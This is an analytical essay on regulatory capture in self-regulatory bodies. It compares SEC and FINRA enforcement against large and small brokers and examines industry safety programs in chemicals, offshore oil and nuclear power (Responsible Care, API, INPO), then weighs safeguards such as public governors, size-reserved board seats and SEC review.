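The most direct test of the effect of firm size concerns the SEC. *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (Gadinis 2012) studied the agency's actions up to April 2007. The SEC charged only the company, and no individuals, in 40% of actions against big firms and 10% of actions against smaller firms.

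Gadinis also compared cases that involved the same violation and similar harm to investors. Big firms and their employees were more likely to face an administrative proceeding at the SEC instead of a lawsuit. That made a large difference to their careers. According to Tierney's summary of the study, the SEC almost always imposed a bar after a court found a violation, but in only 20% of administrative cases. Even among administrative cases, big-firm defendants were less likely to receive a bar.

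The SEC may have innocent reasons to charge a large company without charging any of its employees. The owner of a ten-person firm may have committed the violation himself, whereas a failure at a large firm may involve so many people that the SEC can't prove any one of them responsible. The large firm also has more money to compensate investors. These reasons don't explain why two employees who did similar harm should receive different punishments, which Gadinis found harder to justify. According to an abstract reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *From the Department of No Surprise*, his study found no support for the idea that big firms commit different kinds of violations. It suggests that they may benefit from their greater resources, or from SEC officials who see them as future employers.

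However, his data cover only the actions the SEC brought. If it pursued borderline violations at big, famous firms but only flagrant ones at small firms, the big-firm defendants would have deserved milder treatment. Controls for the type of violation and the harm to investors reduce this problem, but they can't account for how strong the evidence was in each case.

Urska Velikonja, a law professor, later found a similar pattern when examining all 1,620 settlements filed with the SEC in fiscal years 2008 to 2017 for Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018). In 762 of them, firms would by law automatically lose certain privileges, such as easier access to private investors, unless the SEC granted a waiver. The SEC granted waivers in 197 of these cases, or 26%. Most of the waivers went to large companies, while nearly all the 565 cases without one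 involved smaller firms.

J.W. Verret, another law professor, defended the pattern by arguing that larger firms have "much more robust compliance systems". If he is right, a violation at a large firm is more likely to be the work of a few employees who evaded its controls. That explanation is less convincing for JPMorgan, which received waivers in seven cases over the decade. The SEC doesn't disclose the waivers it refuses, so the count doesn't show whether small firms were refused waivers or never asked for them.

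The SEC has no member firms, so member votes and committee seats can't explain how it treats large companies. An SRO might be lenient toward large firms for the same reasons the SEC is, even if the SRO's members had no say in its decisions.

### Football teams that suddenly started winning

Economists have looked for favoritism in the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports. Its members compete for players but long agreed to give them little more than scholarships and expenses, so a college could gain an advantage by secretly paying more. Arthur Fleisher, Brian Goff and Robert Tollison treated this agreement as a cartel in *The National Collegiate Athletic Association: A Study in Cartel Behavior* (1992).

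Researchers compared major football programs' win-loss records with their NCAA penalties. The NCAA was more likely to punish a college whose winning percentage fluctuated than one that won or lost consistently. The researchers argued that enforcement protected the traditional powers from colleges that had recently improved.

One objection is that a losing team may suddenly start winning because it has started paying players. The NCAA can't see secret payments, so it may reasonably investigate teams with suspicious results. Fluctuating results therefore indicate both that a college threatens the traditional powers and that it may be guilty. A traditional power that had paid its players every year would not attract this suspicion, so it would benefit even if nobody at the NCAA meant to protect it.

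In 2006, Craig Depken and Dennis Wilson tested a related prediction, that more NCAA enforcement would make competition less even if it protected the traditional powers. They found that more enforcement was associated with more balanced competition, although more severe punishments were associated with less balance. This is evidence against favoritism, but it isn't decisive, because rules against payments could make most teams more equal even if the NCAA spared a few favorites.

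### Separating capture from the other advantages of size

None of these studies shows that large members steered an SRO's discipline. CSG Law's figures justify investigating the question, and Gadinis's study gives good reason to think that large firms can get milder treatment from a regulator. To attribute milder treatment to an SRO's governance, researchers would need to show that it depends on who governs the SRO.

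Researchers could compare how FINRA and the SEC handle the same violations. Suppose FINRA charged an individual in only 30% of its actions against large firms and 90% of those against small firms, while the SEC's figures were 60% and 90%. The large firms would have the same lawyers and compliance systems in both cases, so these would poorly explain FINRA's extra leniency. Researchers could also compare similar cases before and after a change in who makes the decisions, such as when NASD committees lost the power to bring charges in 1996.

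FINRA may now have better records for studying this. According to its 2026 list of changes, staff must describe precedent and any departure from it in their internal authorization memos. A researcher with access to the memos could check whether the departures tend to favor large firms. But staff presumably write them only for cases they want to bring, so the researcher would also need the files on dropped cases.

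Even complete files would not show capture that happens when an SRO writes its rules. If large members persuade it to permit a practice that harms customers, that practice will never appear as a violation, and the SRO can still enforce its rules equally against everyone.

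## Safety self-regulation in chemicals, oil and nuclear power

If fear for a shared reputation leads large firms to police their industry well, it should work best where the danger is a highly visible accident. The chemical, oil and nuclear industries each set up a safety program after a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation, but the programs had very different results.

### Responsible Care

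In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls also showed that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

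The program had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices in all. The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

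Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board of chemical executives called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason is that antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

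King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The program included 130 of those firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated the typical emissions of a plant of a given size in each branch of the industry, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

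Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as were those that polluted more than their peers. After 1990, firms outside the program sped up their yearly emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by only about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants. That gap was statistically significant in the main comparison, but not in one that controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. They conceded that members might have reported their emissions more fully in 1990 or already made the easy cuts.

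#### Better on accidents than on pollution

The weakness of such comparisons is that companies chose to join. If a company joined because it was struggling with pollution, its slow progress isn't the program's fault. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for circumstances that push a company to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. In an example from an earlier draft, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would also put its Louisiana plant in the program without otherwise changing that plant's emissions.

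Using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so a member's plant was about four years behind a similar plant outside the program.

The method works only if the New Jersey pressure had no other effect in Louisiana. The estimate would make the program look better than it was if Dow developed cleaner equipment for New Jersey and then also installed it in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. The draft, which used fewer plants, found no average change in most versions of the model, but in a few it found that pollution relative to plant size rose by 7% to 9%. The evidence that the program didn't reduce pollution is consistent across the studies, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

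The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. They also estimated a reduction of 5.75 per 100 in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is doubtful, because it's hard to see how one category of accident could fall by more than accidents as a whole unless the others rose.

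The reputation argument predicts this contrast. An explosion at one plant hurts the reputation of every chemical company. Routine emissions cost money to reduce, and few people outside the industry can tell whether a particular plant emits more than it should. King and Lenox suggested that membership could even act as a "smoke screen" that made clean and dirty companies look alike.

#### Outside certification

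In response to the research, the association said it had since replaced the program's old codes with "a modernized management system" and added a security program with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member needed certification by an outside auditor.

Two studies used that change to test whether the auditors made a difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the program between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for the frequency and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. Neither result rules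 out a small benefit. Certification may have had little or no effect because an auditor can certify that a company has a system for managing pollution without requiring the company to pollute less.

#### Capture or missing sanctions

The studies don't compare how the association treated large and small members, so they don't show that the largest chemical companies captured it. Large companies had the most valuable reputations to protect, which gave them strong reasons to join whether they meant to clean up or to use membership as cover.

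The results show that when a program has no sanctions, polluters can join to improve their image and then do little, and the association has no practical way to stop them. A harsher interpretation is that the program was meant to be weak. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft cites Givel, who used previously confidential association documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If he is right, the whole industry captured the program.

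### A lobbyist that wrote the safety standards

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. The commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP, which operated the well, and by the contractors Halliburton and Transocean. It said the mistakes put the safety culture of the entire industry in doubt.

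*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's report, examined the American Petroleum Institute (API). API wrote the industry's technical standards, which the Interior Department had long adopted as federal regulations. API was also the industry's main lobbyist and regularly opposed safety rules that would raise its members' costs.

The commission concluded that the lobbying had compromised the standards. An industry representative told it that API's proposals had increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily meet. Because the government relied on API's work, the weaknesses in API's standards carried over into federal regulation. At the time of the blowout, federal rules contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well, and none for the pressure test that shows whether oil and gas can leak into it.

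For years API also led opposition to a federal rule that would have required every operator to have a complete safety management system. Many of the companies drilling in the Gulf already worked under such rules in the North Sea. The Interior Department made the systems mandatory only after the blowout, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach. From 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters.

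API rejected the criticism. Its director for exploration and production, Erik Milito, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). But the commission's report also lists 79 occasions between 1996 and 2009 when operators in the Gulf lost control of a well.

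#### Who benefited from weak standards

A standard that almost everyone can meet mainly helps the companies with the worst practices. Some of the largest companies did more than API's standards required. ExxonMobil had introduced its own safety system in 1992, after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, and Shell voluntarily used the stricter British approach in American waters. If the largest companies had wanted to use API's standards to burden smaller rivals, they would have pushed for strict ones. API works by consensus, which tends to give reluctant members a veto. API looks captured by the industry as a whole.

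Large companies did not always behave well, however. BP had overtaken Shell in the Gulf, and an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that BP had measured and rewarded the prevention of personal injuries, such as slips and sprains, but had neglected the hazards that cause explosions. BP's record in the Gulf before 2010 was reportedly excellent, so other companies might not have seen the danger even if they had looked.

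Large and small companies divided over how to contain the next spill. Four of the five biggest oil companies committed $1 billion to a new company with equipment for capping deepwater wells. Other operators could join it or buy its services, but many independent producers worried about cost and access. A cheaper system from Helix, a contractor that had helped to contain the Macondo spill, appealed to them more. The commission recommended an independent advisory board for any such company, to keep it from putting its founders' short-term interests first.

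#### The Center for Offshore Safety

The commission wanted the oil industry to set up a safety institute that would audit companies and share what it learned. It insisted that the institute operate apart from API. It argued that an advocacy organization with a record of opposing safety rules could neither change the industry's culture nor persuade the public that the culture had changed.

The industry accepted the first half of this advice. In March 2011 API's board endorsed a plan for a Center for Offshore Safety, according to Petroleum News' *API endorses Center for Offshore Safety* (2011). The National Academies describe the center as industry-sponsored and affiliated with API. Senior managers of the member companies sit on its governing board, according to testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee. SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety*, a wiki page, says API and its members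 fund the center and its first executive director had spent 40 years at Shell.

Federal rules require offshore operators to have a safety management system and to have auditors check it, and the center accredits those auditors. World Oil (2022) counted five accredited auditing firms and estimated that the center represented about 75% of the offshore industry, measured by hours worked.

That still left about a quarter of the work outside. The National Academies suggested that the center could become the industry's independent safety organization if companies working in the Gulf had to join, according to *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* in Oil & Gas Journal. The director replied that the center was already working on the problems the Academies had identified.

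The people who would have to discipline a large oil company include executives of large oil companies, and the center lacks the separation from API that the commission considered essential. The center's ties to API don't prove that it is lenient toward API's largest members.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The commission's model for a safety institute was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before then, according to Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The utilities learned from the accident that one badly run plant could ruin them all.

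INPO is governed and funded much like the other bodies. Its board consists mainly of utilities' chief executives, and members pay according to how many reactors they own. But it inspects its members more closely. The Oil Spill Commission reported in 2011 that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only.

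An inspection takes five or six weeks. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks at the site, where it watches operators handle simulated emergencies and, when possible, start up or shut down the reactor. It writes its report in the fifth week and may spend a sixth going over it with INPO's president. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

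INPO then grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10% to 15%, or seven to ten sites, get a 3 or 4. A 5 means problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain the grade to the others on the spot, and they may respond by lending staff. At the dinner, before a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants that received a 1.

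Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers damage at nuclear sites, also charges lower premiums to sites with good INPO grades. It requires its customers to belong to INPO or to show that they have equally good oversight. Membership is nominally voluntary, but no utility has ever left, and the insurer's board would quickly consider dropping one that did.

#### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which served one of the country's largest cities. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO wasn't satisfied with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections, met with company officials and sent letters explaining its concerns in more detail.

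These concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, to order the plant shut down. Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed, and INPO criticized the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The British Bankers' Association, by contrast, never removed a bank from the LIBOR panel, even after years of warnings. At Peach Bottom, executives from other utilities helped end the careers of their peers at a major company. But this took more than three years, and INPO's private pressure had not been enough before the NRC closed the plant. King and Lenox recount that Rees credited much of INPO's strength to the presence of the NRC, calling the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

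#### The cost of secrecy

INPO shows its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers, though the insurer visits to look at the grades. When it passes a lesson from one plant to the others, it removes the plant's name. It meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies the agency about serious problems at particular plants. By 2000 it had chosen to reveal an assessment to the NRC only twice, according to King and Lenox.

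Secrecy has a purpose, since a plant manager will probably tell a visiting engineer more if the conversation won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But people who live beside a plant graded 4 don't know its grade, so they can't press the utility to improve. Outsiders also can't check whether INPO grades large utilities more gently than small ones. The Peach Bottom case became public because it went so badly wrong, and hardly anyone would know if INPO had quietly excused another large member.

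The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigor and skepticism. It has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Published grades would help answer both criticisms.

The nuclear industry's safety record improved. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer, and a measure of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. It is uncertain how much INPO contributed, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Economists could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

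### Comparing the three industries

Five conditions help to explain why nuclear operators policed one another more strictly.

| | Chemicals | Offshore oil | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do members compete for customers? | Yes | Yes, and they guard their technology from one another | Little when INPO began, because government regulation limited competition |
| Does one firm's accident hurt all? | Yes, though less clearly for routine pollution | Yes: the 2010 spill brought a moratorium on deepwater drilling | Yes: Three Mile Island held back the industry for three decades |
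| Can peers see violations? | Poorly at first, through self-assessments; outside auditors since 2005 | Partly, through accredited auditors, but rigs move and designs vary | Yes, through long inspections by other utilities' staff |
| What sanctions does the body have? | Peer pressure and expulsion, which it had not used by 2000 | Little beyond withholding a certificate | Grades read out to peers, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance |
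| Does a regulator stand behind it? | Regulators enforce pollution law, not the program's codes | Yes, since 2010 for safety management systems | Yes, and it can close a plant |

Nuclear power has the more favorable answer in every row, so the table can't show which condition matters most. Comparisons within a single industry are more useful because fewer things change at once.

Oil companies' safety records suggest that regulators matter a great deal. The same companies had fewer deaths where governments demanded more of them, although the work and the weather also differ between the Gulf and the North Sea. Responsible Care's experience with auditors suggests that making violations easier to see achieves little if nobody punishes them. The program had better results on accidents than on pollution, which suggests that companies restrain one another more when they expect to share the blame.

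Peer pressure seems to depend on the other conditions. Executives of leading chemical companies also pressed laggards at industry meetings, according to research that the Oil Spill Commission cited, but had no independent inspection reports to confront them with. A nuclear executive with a bad grade faced colleagues who had sent their own engineers to his plant, shared an insurer with him and knew that the NRC could shut him down.

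None of these comparisons isolates the effect of competition. Nuclear utilities gained little from another utility's troubles because they could rarely take its customers. They also had the strongest regulator and the most to fear from one another's accidents, so their record can't show whether they would have been as strict, or as fair, with a direct rival.

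## Safeguards against control by large members

Brokers compete for the same customers, so their SRO can't count on the shared fear that made nuclear operators strict with one another. It relies more on formal safeguards, many of which date from a scandal at the NASD. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to enforce its rules against market makers on its Nasdaq market, who had coordinated prices and harassed colleagues who didn't go along. The SEC found that the market makers' influence over the NASD had made the damage worse.

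Peirce (2015) writes in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that the NASD had to agree to give public members a larger role on its board, make its staff more independent, have professional staff chair disciplinary hearings, and adopt uniform guidelines for admitting and regulating members. The NASD later gave up Nasdaq, and in 2007 it became part of FINRA.

FINRA is a good test of such safeguards, but several were introduced together, so it's hard to tell how much any one of them helped. Government review has the most evidence behind it, and private lawsuits have some. Support for public governors and for seats reserved by firm size comes mostly from argument rather than evidence.

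### Public governors

Public governors protect board decisions, such as approving rules and overseeing management. They have much less influence on individual cases, which staff and hearing panels decide. In *FINRA Governance Review*, Stoltmann and Edwards trace the idea of public governors to the Great Depression, when the New York Stock Exchange voted to add three public members to its board of thirty. The NASD accepted a non-industry majority after the 1996 scandal.

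FINRA lists 22 governors: 11 public, 10 from the industry, and the chief executive. In 2017 it had 13 public governors, enough to win a vote of the full board on their own. The public governors are now one vote short of a majority, and the industry governors are two short. The reversal FINRA has asked the SEC to allow would shift the board's balance further toward the industry.

The chair of FINRA's board is an industry governor, Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage company. He has held the post since February 2025, and FINRA announced in July 2026 that large firms had re-elected him to the board. Executives of J.P. Morgan and Merrill also have seats, as does the chief legal officer of Robinhood, which paid about a third of FINRA's fines in one recent year.

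A governor in his position needs to stay out of decisions that affect his employer, though his seat isn't evidence of favoritism. The SEC has not always checked whether governors do this. Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The SEC told the auditors that it periodically checked whether FINRA's board had the right mix of members, but had not examined conflicts of interest or recusals.

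#### Who counts as public

In 2017, Stoltmann and Edwards argued that many of FINRA's public governors gave the industry extra representation. Stoltmann was president of PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, and Edwards was a law professor. FINRA's by-laws barred public governors from having a "material business relationship" with a broker or an SRO but did not define the phrase. The SEC is stricter about its own staff, who may not work for any company it regulates, even as directors.

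Their main example was William Heyman, who chaired FINRA's board as a public governor in 2017. He was then chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers and had spent much of his career at securities firms and two years as a senior SEC official. He had joined the NASD's board as an industry governor. The NASD relabeled him "non-industry" in 2005 and public in 2006, although his employer had not changed. He was also a director of a bank whose subsidiary belonged to FINRA.

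Two of the eleven public governors on FINRA's current board are former executives of the brokerages Piper Sandler and Morgan Stanley. Three are former senior securities regulators, and one is the general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund. FINRA lists none of the eleven as representing an organization of small investors.

There is a reasonable case for choosing governors who know the business. A governor who doesn't understand how brokers make money will struggle to challenge the staff or the industry governors. Retired executives no longer have an employer to please, but they may still regard their old firms' practices as normal. Governors' careers are only indirect evidence of how they behave, and their votes would be better evidence, but the board meets in private.

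The industry can also get around the safeguard through the way public governors are chosen. The board appoints them from candidates recommended by its Nominating Committee, which must have at least as many public governors as industry governors. If the committee has three of each, one public governor who sympathizes with the industry gives the industry a majority of four to two. In 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator proposed that investors' organizations help choose the public governors. This would make it harder for the industry to choose its own overseers, but it would also give the organizations' leaders power that investors had not voted to give them.

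### Seats reserved by firm size

FINRA reserves three of its seven elected seats for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large firms. Firms vote only for candidates in their own size class, according to a June 2026 FINRA *Election Notice*. This stops any one size class from filling all the elected seats. Small firms could do so if each firm had one vote for every seat, and a few very large firms could if votes were weighted by revenue.

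Whether this is fair to small firms depends on what the seats should represent. The firm counts below come from FINRA's *Election Notice* (April 2026), and the broker counts are FINRA's for 2025.

| | Small firms (1–150 brokers) | Large firms (500 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 2,847 | 156 |
| Brokers | 60,329 | 540,984 |
| Elected seats | 3 | 3 |
| Firms per seat | 949 | 52 |
| Brokers per seat | About 20,100 | About 180,300 |

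A large firm has about 18 times as much representation as a small one, but per broker, small firms have about nine times as much as large ones. Large firms also vary in size, and one with 500 brokers votes in the same class as Raymond James, which has had close to 8,000 advisers in a single division.

Candidates can get on the ballot without the Nominating Committee's support if they collect petitions from 3% of the firms in their class, which in 2026 meant 5 large firms or 86 small ones. That year the committee nominated Curtis for the large-firm seat and nobody for the small-firm seat, so every small-firm candidate had to qualify by petition. Jay Gettenberg, who runs a small brokerage and a business that handles financial reporting for other brokers, won the small-firm seat. Small firms can therefore elect a governor the committee did not choose, at least when it has no nominee of its own.

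Three governors out of 22 can argue against a rule and warn other small firms about it, but they can't block it. The board appoints three more industry governors according to their type of business, and nothing reserves those seats for small firms. The safeguard hardly extends to disciplinary cases. CSG Law counted a rise in actions against small firms, and if that rise is real, it happened while small firms had their reserved seats.

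### Professional staff and hearing officers

Taking charging decisions away from member committees made it harder for a firm to harm a particular competitor, because members no longer decided whether to charge their own rivals. Peirce quotes the law professor Barbara Black, who called the 1996 settlement an important milestone in the NASD's change into "a professional regulator largely independent of its membership".

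A FINRA employee now presides at hearings, but the two industry panelists can still outvote that employee. The panelists know the trade, but they may work for the respondent's competitors. A large firm that can no longer vote on a charge can still try to influence the staff who decide, for example by hiring examiners who have treated it leniently.

Black described who makes the decisions, but that doesn't show whether the decisions became fairer. The argument for professional hearing officers is mainly the common-sense one that someone who doesn't compete with the accused firm has one less reason to want it punished.

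### Separating the regulator from the market

A market that earns fees from a trader has a reason not to report him, so separating regulation from the market mainly protects surveillance. In 1996, the SEC was particularly concerned that the NASD's regulatory staff lacked independence from Nasdaq. Separate subsidiaries under one owner were a weak remedy, since Nasdaq's employees still did not tell NASD Regulation about MarketXT's unpaid bills in 2002.

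Members voted in 2000 to make Nasdaq an independent, for-profit company, and it became a separate exchange in 2006. FINRA therefore no longer shares in Nasdaq's profits. But the people who run a market still see many suspicious trades first, and separate ownership doesn't make them pass that information on.

Separation also led exchanges to pay FINRA to do regulatory work for them. *Reforming FINRA* (Burton, 2017), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, put the income from these contracts at $126 million a year, about an eighth of FINRA's budget. An exchange that found FINRA too strict might hire someone else or do the work itself. MarketXT is good evidence that partial separation can fail, but it doesn't show that full separation works.

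### Money that members can't withhold

Secure funding protects every stage, since an SRO without money can't examine anyone. FINRA's funding is secure because membership is compulsory. A member that refused to pay, as the accountants did with their overseer's invoices, could not stay in business. FINRA also had about $2 billion in cash and investments when Burton wrote, enough to run for roughly two years without income.

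Large members can affect the budget less visibly by pressing the board to keep fees low, or by moving business into investment advice, which FINRA doesn't regulate. Competition between markets can also reduce the money available for regulation, without anyone intending it. The SEC noted in 2004 that an exchange that loses trading to its rivals also loses the revenue that pays for regulation, while its duty to supervise its members stays the same.

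The accountants' boycott shows how much damage members can do when funding is voluntary, but it isn't evidence that a well-funded SRO will be tough on its largest members. Guaranteed income also means that members can't punish a wasteful or unreasonable SRO by leaving, which is the simplest way to do it.

### Published case data

Data on cases would let outsiders check how a self-regulatory body chooses its targets, the stage that is hardest to see. FINRA publishes totals but doesn't break them down by firm size. Burton points out that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to FINRA and that its disciplinary hearings are generally closed to the public.

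The available data have been useful. Burton cites a study of financial advisers' disciplinary records, which found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and more than 15% did at some of the largest firms. He concedes that outsiders can't tell whether such figures reflect bad conduct or strict enforcement.

A method that FINRA's own economists used in a 2015 working paper could help with that problem. They estimated each broker's risk of harming investors, and the riskiest fifth accounted for more than 55% of the harmful events. If researchers found that FINRA had charged brokers at small firms twice as often as brokers at large firms with the same predicted risk, that would be much better evidence of bias than a count of cases. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because the predictions would depend partly on records from past enforcement.

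Publishing enforcement data is a weaker safeguard if an SRO includes the cases it brings but leaves out the ones it drops. A useful release would cover both, giving the firm's size, the suspected violation and the reason for closing the matter, but not the firm's name. The evidence so far shows that such data help outsiders spot patterns. It is plausible, but not yet shown, that publication would make an SRO fairer.

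### Government review of rules and penalties

Since 1975, an SRO's rules have needed the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also amend them and hear appeals against penalties. Even before then, it could disallow rules, and in 1942 it protected small firms by striking down the NASD's minimum-capital requirement. The 1996 reforms are stronger evidence that government oversight works as a safeguard, because the NASD made them only after the SEC had investigated and censured it. The safety records of offshore oil companies under stricter and laxer governments also support this conclusion.

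However, a government with the power to review an SRO may not use it. The 2012 audit found that the SEC had conducted "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay. A large member that wanted to influence FINRA's board between 2005 and 2010 would have had little reason to worry that the SEC would notice.

Appeals can also be slow, and a large company can pay lawyers for years much more easily than a small one can. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) recounts the case of Frank Black, the owner of a small firm in North Carolina. FINRA took four years to investigate him and his firm and impose sanctions of more than $70,000. The SEC took four more years to decide his appeal, and a second round took another two. The group supports Black in court and opposes FINRA's powers, so this is one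 side's account.

Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, objects that the SEC works from the record FINRA compiled, which he calls incomplete. For preventing favoritism, a more serious weakness is that only the firms FINRA punishes have a reason to appeal. If FINRA wrongly drops a case against a large member, the member won't complain, and the SEC may never hear of it. SEC review therefore protects small firms from harsh treatment better than it protects the public from leniency toward large firms.

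### Private lawsuits

Hydrolevel and Carlon each won damages after competitors misused a standard-setting body, and both bodies then changed their procedures. Lawsuits can also force people to hand over documents that no SRO would publish. But lawsuits come late and are harder to win against a company that acted alone.

A brokerage that thinks FINRA has mistreated it to please a larger competitor can't sue FINRA for damages as Hydrolevel sued ASME. Burton quotes a federal appeals court which held that an SRO and its officers have absolute immunity from private damages suits over their regulatory work, including failures to act. The case concerned the merger that created FINRA, and the court held that the immunity also covered how the NASD had solicited its members' votes for the merger.

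This immunity has a good justification. Without it, almost everyone FINRA bars would have an incentive to sue, and its staff might become timid. But the immunity also makes the two safeguards with the most evidence behind them partly alternatives. Members of a private standards body can sue it but may have no agency to appeal to. FINRA's members can appeal to the SEC, but because they can't sue FINRA for damages, they depend heavily on the SEC paying attention.

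### The complaint that FINRA answers to nobody

Some critics think these safeguards have worked too well. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued that FINRA is no longer a self-regulator. An ordinary SRO answers to its members, and a government agency answers to the public through Congress, the president and the courts. In her view, FINRA answers to neither its members nor the public, and its monopoly protects it from close oversight.

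Burton reached the same conclusion by counting seats. Industry governors held 10 of the 23 seats on FINRA's board (43%) when he wrote, so he thought it wrong to call FINRA an SRO. FINRA can shut a firm out of the business, but it doesn't have to follow the laws that make federal agencies consult the public on proposed rules, open their meetings or weigh costs against benefits. A firm can't refuse to deal with FINRA, as it could with a private company, and lacks the legal protections it would have against a government.

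Burton and the investors' lawyers disagree about who controls the board. Burton counted every public governor as independent of the industry, while Stoltmann and Edwards looked at where they had worked. Both criticisms may be partly true, because small brokers and investors can both lack influence over a board that appoints nearly two thirds of its own members.

Reducing members' power over an SRO removes useful pressure as well as harmful pressure. Suppose FINRA adopted a pointless rule that cost every member $50,000 a year. Members of a traditional SRO could vote out the governors responsible, but FINRA's members elect only seven of its 22 governors. The same limit stops large members from voting out governors who have been strict with them. With members less able to hold governors to account, someone else has to oversee the SRO.

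Independence from members also doesn't guarantee that rules will suit small firms. Burton claims that FINRA's rules are a key reason the number of small brokers has declined. Professional staff who have never run a ten-person firm could write rules with high fixed costs even if no large firm asked them to.

Burton saw three options for FINRA: return it to industry control, absorb it into the SEC, or keep it and reform it. He thought reform was most likely to succeed. Industry control would revive the conflicts that led to the 1996 reforms. Even the professors William Birdthistle and Todd Henderson, whom Burton quotes in favor of self-regulation, think it could match outside regulation only "so long as the few do not control the regulatory process".

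### The alternatives of 2004

The SEC considered a similar range of choices in its 2004 release on self-regulation. Peirce counts seven, from improving the existing system to having the SEC regulate brokers directly. Each would have reduced one problem but caused another.

At the time, about 180 firms belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, so they faced two sets of rules and examinations. The SEC described a hybrid model in which one SRO would regulate all brokers as businesses while each exchange policed its own trading. The main securities trade group preferred this model, and the merger that created FINRA in 2007 produced something close to it, but also gave FINRA a monopoly.

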